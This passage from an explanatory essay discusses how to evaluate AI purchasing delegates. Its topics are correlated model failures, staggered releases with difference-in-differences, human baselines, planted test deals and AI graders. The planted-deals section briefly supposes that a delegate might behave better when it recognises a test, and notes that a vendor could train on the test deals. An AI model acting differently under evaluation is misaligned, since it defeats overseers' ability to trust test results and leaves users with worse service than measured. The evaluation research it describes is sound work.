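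They also measured how alike two models' ordinary writing was by compressing their responses to 100 open-ended prompts, because two texts that share patterns compress into a smaller file. They corrected for similarity that came only from the mix of characters. The pairs that wrote most alike scored 0.167 for shared failure, compared with 0.086 for the least alike. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference (0.141 against 0.139). A vendor could therefore use compression to choose a rival for comparison, although even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance would explain.

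Forecasts show s more directly, because their errors have a direction. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. On average, Claude Sonnet's forecasts were 7 percentage points too high, GPT-4o's 12 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 14. Comparing the models would reveal differences of 2 to 7 points, but not that all three models' forecasts were too high on average.

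Spiro puts more weight on the average correlation between the models' errors, which was 0.77. That figure probably overstates their shared flaws, because each error also reflects the unpredictability of the event. For example, forecasters who correctly gave every coin toss a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors.

Shared mistakes can also be very specific. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They then ran a million random inputs through the 48 programs that had passed a first check and compared the outputs with a reference program's. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115 such inputs. Many programs made the same mistake in geometry. To test whether three points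 fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The mistake appeared in programs from several vendors' agents, but the programs from OpenAI's Codex had no failures, so a comparison with them would have exposed it.

Ron and colleagues then let every possible trio of programs vote on each output. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst trio on 419. Voting corrected mistakes that only one program in a trio made, but not mistakes that two of the three shared.

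A different model helps somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write solutions to 224 programming problems. In 66% of the pairs of solutions they analysed, the two failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain. A vote among five solutions from a mix of models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% when all five came from one model. Changing the prompt made little difference.

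Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that all such results depend on what counts as independent. Suppose half of an exam is easy and half is hard, and two unrelated models each correctly answer 95% of the easy questions and 35% of the hard ones. Each is wrong on 35% of the exam, so under a baseline that ignores difficulty, both would be wrong on about 12% of it. With difficulty taken into account, both will be wrong on about 21%.

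When Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty in data similar to that of Kim and colleagues, the excess correlation shrank sharply and in some cases became slightly negative. Some excess correlation remained in the larger group of mostly open models, where it seemed to depend on who had built the models. But the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so questions that all the models missed because of a shared blind spot would look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation among them seemed to vanish, and it reappeared as they added other companies' models.

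Comparing a delegate with another model misses the loss when both fail, whether they share a blind spot or the task is hard. The cause does matter for the remedy, because a model with different training may lack the blind spot but find the hard task just as hard.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) explains why hiring another vendor doesn't guarantee independence. Vendors train on overlapping public text and may also use similar training methods and tools. Ghanem proposes measuring the overlap for each pair of models, one doing the work and the other checking it, by dividing the checker's miss rate on the first model's own mistakes by its miss rate on independently planted mistakes. If a rival's model misses 60% of a delegate's own mistakes but only 20% of planted ones, the ratio is 3, and the rival model's approval of a deal is worth much less than its general record suggests.

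### A new version for a random half of users

If a vendor releases a new version to everyone at once, it can't separate the effect of the version from that of the market. It can avoid this by giving the new version to a random half of its users first. Here are invented average savings for 10,000 purchases a month:

| Group | May | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version in both months | $700 | $400 | −$300 |
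| New version from June | $690 | $540 | −$150 |

Prices rose in June, so both groups saved less than in May. But savings fell by $150 less in the group with the new version, so the new version saves about $150 more per car. Economists call this calculation a difference in differences:

(q_new + c_June − q_old − c_May) − (c_June − c_May) = q_new − q_old

Had the vendor switched everyone in June, it would have seen average savings fall by about $150 and might have withdrawn the better version.

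Subtracting the May results also removes any lasting difference between the groups. This is most useful when the groups are not random, such as when the vendor upgrades its most active customers first. With random groups, the June results are enough on their own. If different people buy cars each month, the June comparison is also more precise, with a standard error of about $12, compared with $17 for the difference in differences.

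The test costs the waiting users money. The 5,000 people who kept the old version lost $150 each in June, or $750,000 in total. If the vendor had held back 500 people instead, they would have lost $75,000, and the standard error of the June comparison would have risen to only about $28.

The two groups also must not affect each other. If dealers responded to the new version's tougher haggling by raising their quotes to everyone, the old version's users would pay more too, and the new version would look better than it is.

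Comparing two versions doesn't reveal flaws they share, and versions from one vendor may share more flaws than models from rival vendors do. In the larger of the two groups of models that Kim and colleagues studied, pairs from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs from different companies. In one setting of the CAVEAT shopping tests described earlier, a staggered release of GPT-5.5 would have shown a 12-point improvement over GPT-5, but not that the new version still failed in 88% of cases.

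### Human negotiators

Comparing AI models with people can reveal a flaw that all the models share, as long as people don't share it. In the forecasting experiment, Spiro scored forecasts by their average squared error, so lower is better. The three models scored between 0.161 and 0.183, so they look about equally good when compared only with one another. The pooled forecasts of people on the prediction site Metaculus scored 0.084. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the people could follow the news, while the models saw only each question and its background text.

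A vendor could run a similar check by sending some randomly chosen purchases to hired negotiators. If each purchase took five hours at $40 an hour, 100 of them would cost $20,000. Suppose the standard deviation is $300 for the negotiators' skill and the usual $600 for luck. Their average would have a standard error of about $67, small enough to reveal a shared flaw that costs several hundred dollars per purchase. But negotiators on a fixed fee may not try very hard, and a mediocre delegate would then compare well with them.

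People and models also share some weaknesses, such as anchoring, the tendency to let the first number mentioned influence later judgements. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), AI agents haggled over a camera, and deals generally closed at higher prices when the seller opened at $550 than at $520. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that in a market of AI traders, the first offer influenced the other side's opening offers, although the rules didn't require this. If a dealer's high first quote costs both people and delegates $300, comparing them won't reveal the loss.

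Models may have learned some of these weaknesses from human writing. Spiro compared how much models and people overestimated the probability of events in five subject areas. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, their overestimates had a correlation of 0.87, and on technology both were about 25 points too high. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases, but five subjects is a very small sample, and a run of unexpected outcomes in one subject would push the errors of both models and people in the same direction.

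People who agree can also be wrong. The interceptor experiment repeated one from 1986, in which 27 programmers from two universities worked separately on the same task. Their programs also failed on the same inputs far more than chance would explain, often because of mistakes in geometry.

The human standard will also become less independent if negotiators start asking AI models for advice. Spiro looked for this influence in 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. People's forecasts did not move significantly towards the models' forecasts after Spiro accounted for both sets of forecasts moving towards the truth. However, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated.

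### The best possible deal

Comparing the delegate with other models or with people means subtracting one possibly flawed result from another. Someone who knows the best possible result can subtract the delegate's result from that instead. For vendor A, the difference is all of s + a, including any part that every other model and human negotiator shares. Comparing models with each other can't reveal a flaw they all share, however many models are included.

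The easiest check of this kind uses the delegate's own records. If the delegate had quotes of $31,400, $31,000 and $30,700 and paid $31,400, it wasted $700. This check would catch a delegate that takes the first quote despite having better ones. But a delegate that writes to only one dealer would pass, because it always takes the best quote it has.

To catch that, an auditor must independently collect quotes for the same car on the same day. The standard then depends on how many quotes the auditor collects. If quotes have a standard deviation of $600, the lowest of three averages $508 below the mean, the lowest of ten $923 and the lowest of 100 about $1,500. A delegate that takes the lowest of three quotes would therefore appear to waste about $1,000 compared with an auditor who gathered 100. Most of that difference is not a flaw in the delegate if contacting 100 dealers would take days or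 if the cheapest car would sell in the meantime, so the auditor should decide in advance how much searching is reasonable.

Another possible standard is the dealer's reservation price, the lowest price the dealer would accept. In the Camry experiment it was $18,000 and the buyer's limit was $22,000, so a buyer who paid $20,500 got $1,500 of the $4,000 available. Real dealers keep this price secret, but a vendor can set it for simulated dealers. The simulated dealers should follow a script or use a different model from the buyer, because a flawed buyer and a flawed seller built on the same model can still agree on $20,000, the midpoint.

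Knowing both limits doesn't settle how much a good buyer should get, since the dealer is also bargaining. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) takes its standard from game theory. Given each side's patience, who makes the first offer, and the buyer's private information, the theory predicts whether a rational buyer will accept in the first round or reject and make a counteroffer in the second. This standard works well in a game with fixed rules, but a car dealer may not behave as the theory assumes.

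A tester has more control with planted deals, which are purchases with a known best answer. Bansal and colleagues could calculate the best possible outcome because they had invented every customer, business and price in their market. When given the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. But when the agents did their own searches, longer lists of results led to worse choices. With 100 results instead of three, the total benefit fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

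Planted deals can also measure a weakness in money. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two products matched on price, ratings and specifications, and added a sales message to one. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, each of six kinds of message won at least 95% of choices, so they looked about equally strong. But the price increase needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. At the top of that range, a model would be as likely to buy $121 headphones with the message as a matching $100 pair without it.

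Planted deals test only the situations that someone thinks to include. The fee clause that affected five of 10,000 users in an earlier example would have about a 22% chance of appearing in 500 test deals drawn at random from ordinary purchases. A delegate might behave better in tests if it can tell them from real purchases. A vendor that trained its model on the test deals could also improve its score without improving its service.

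### When no one knows the right answer

Often a task has no best answer for a tester to plant. One of Kireyev's tasks offered a three-star hotel for $148 with a review score of 8.0, and a four-star hotel in a different neighbourhood for $281 with a score of 8.2. GPT-5.4 chose the cheaper hotel and Phi-4 Mini the more expensive one, and nobody can tell which was right without asking the traveller. A tester could make one hotel cheaper and better in every other respect, but a delegate that passed such an easy test might still misjudge the trade-offs its user cares about.

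Kireyev found that the models that responded to hotels' attributes valued quality above the range that earlier research had found for people. This may be a flaw the models share, but human behaviour is only a rough guide because travellers' own sensitivity to price varies several-fold.

The sales messages raise a similar problem. Buecheler and colleagues tested "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". The two messages state the same fact, so any extra payment is due to the wording. This contrast produced one of the largest price effects. A claim that 10,000 customers chose a product, however, may be real evidence of quality, and no one knows exactly how much that evidence is worth.

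Even a programming task can have more than one right answer. Ron and colleagues counted some programs as wrong because those programs measured an angle from the other side. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they gave different results in close cases because of how the program compared numbers. The specification allowed either method, so a program could meet it and still be marked wrong for differing from the reference program.

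When no answer key exists, having another AI model grade the delegate is just another comparison between models, and it hides the flaws they share. Kim and colleagues tested AI graders on questions with known answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. They also marked down more accurate models for correct answers to questions the graders got wrong.

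### Combining the standards

Each standard suits different flaws. In this table, "yes" means that the standard can reveal the flaw if there are enough purchases:

| Flaw | Other copies | Previous version | Rival's model | People | Planted deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy has an outdated price guide | Yes | No | No | No | Only if run on that copy |
| The new version concedes too early | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
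| Every version from this vendor concedes too early | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every vendor's model takes the first offer, but people compare | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A high first quote sways models and people equally | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Planted deals can reveal more of the shared flaws than the other tests, so a vendor should run them before release. It can then release the version to a random subset of its users, in case real dealers behave differently from simulated ones. Comparisons with rivals and people are slower and need outside buyers, so a consumer organisation might run them once or twice a year. None of these tests would find the one customer whose copy has an outdated price guide, so the vendor still has to compare copies with one another continuously.

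An outside test also makes the copies' average more informative. In the earlier example of a $500 shortfall in savings, the vendor's uncertainty about the delegate's quality stayed at $166 no matter how many users it had. A set of planted deals that measured quality with a standard error of $100 would reduce that uncertainty to about $86. If the tests showed the delegate falls $100 short of a sound one, most of the remaining $400 would be due to the market. This assumes the delegate haggles with real dealers about as well as in the tests.

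Catching the rare fee clause takes both kinds of check. The clause is too unusual to appear in most test sets, but it costs each affected user $3,000, so those users stand out. The vendor can replay one of their purchases on fresh copies. If all the copies misread the clause, the vendor can add the dealer's messages from that purchase to its planted deals and test the next version on them.
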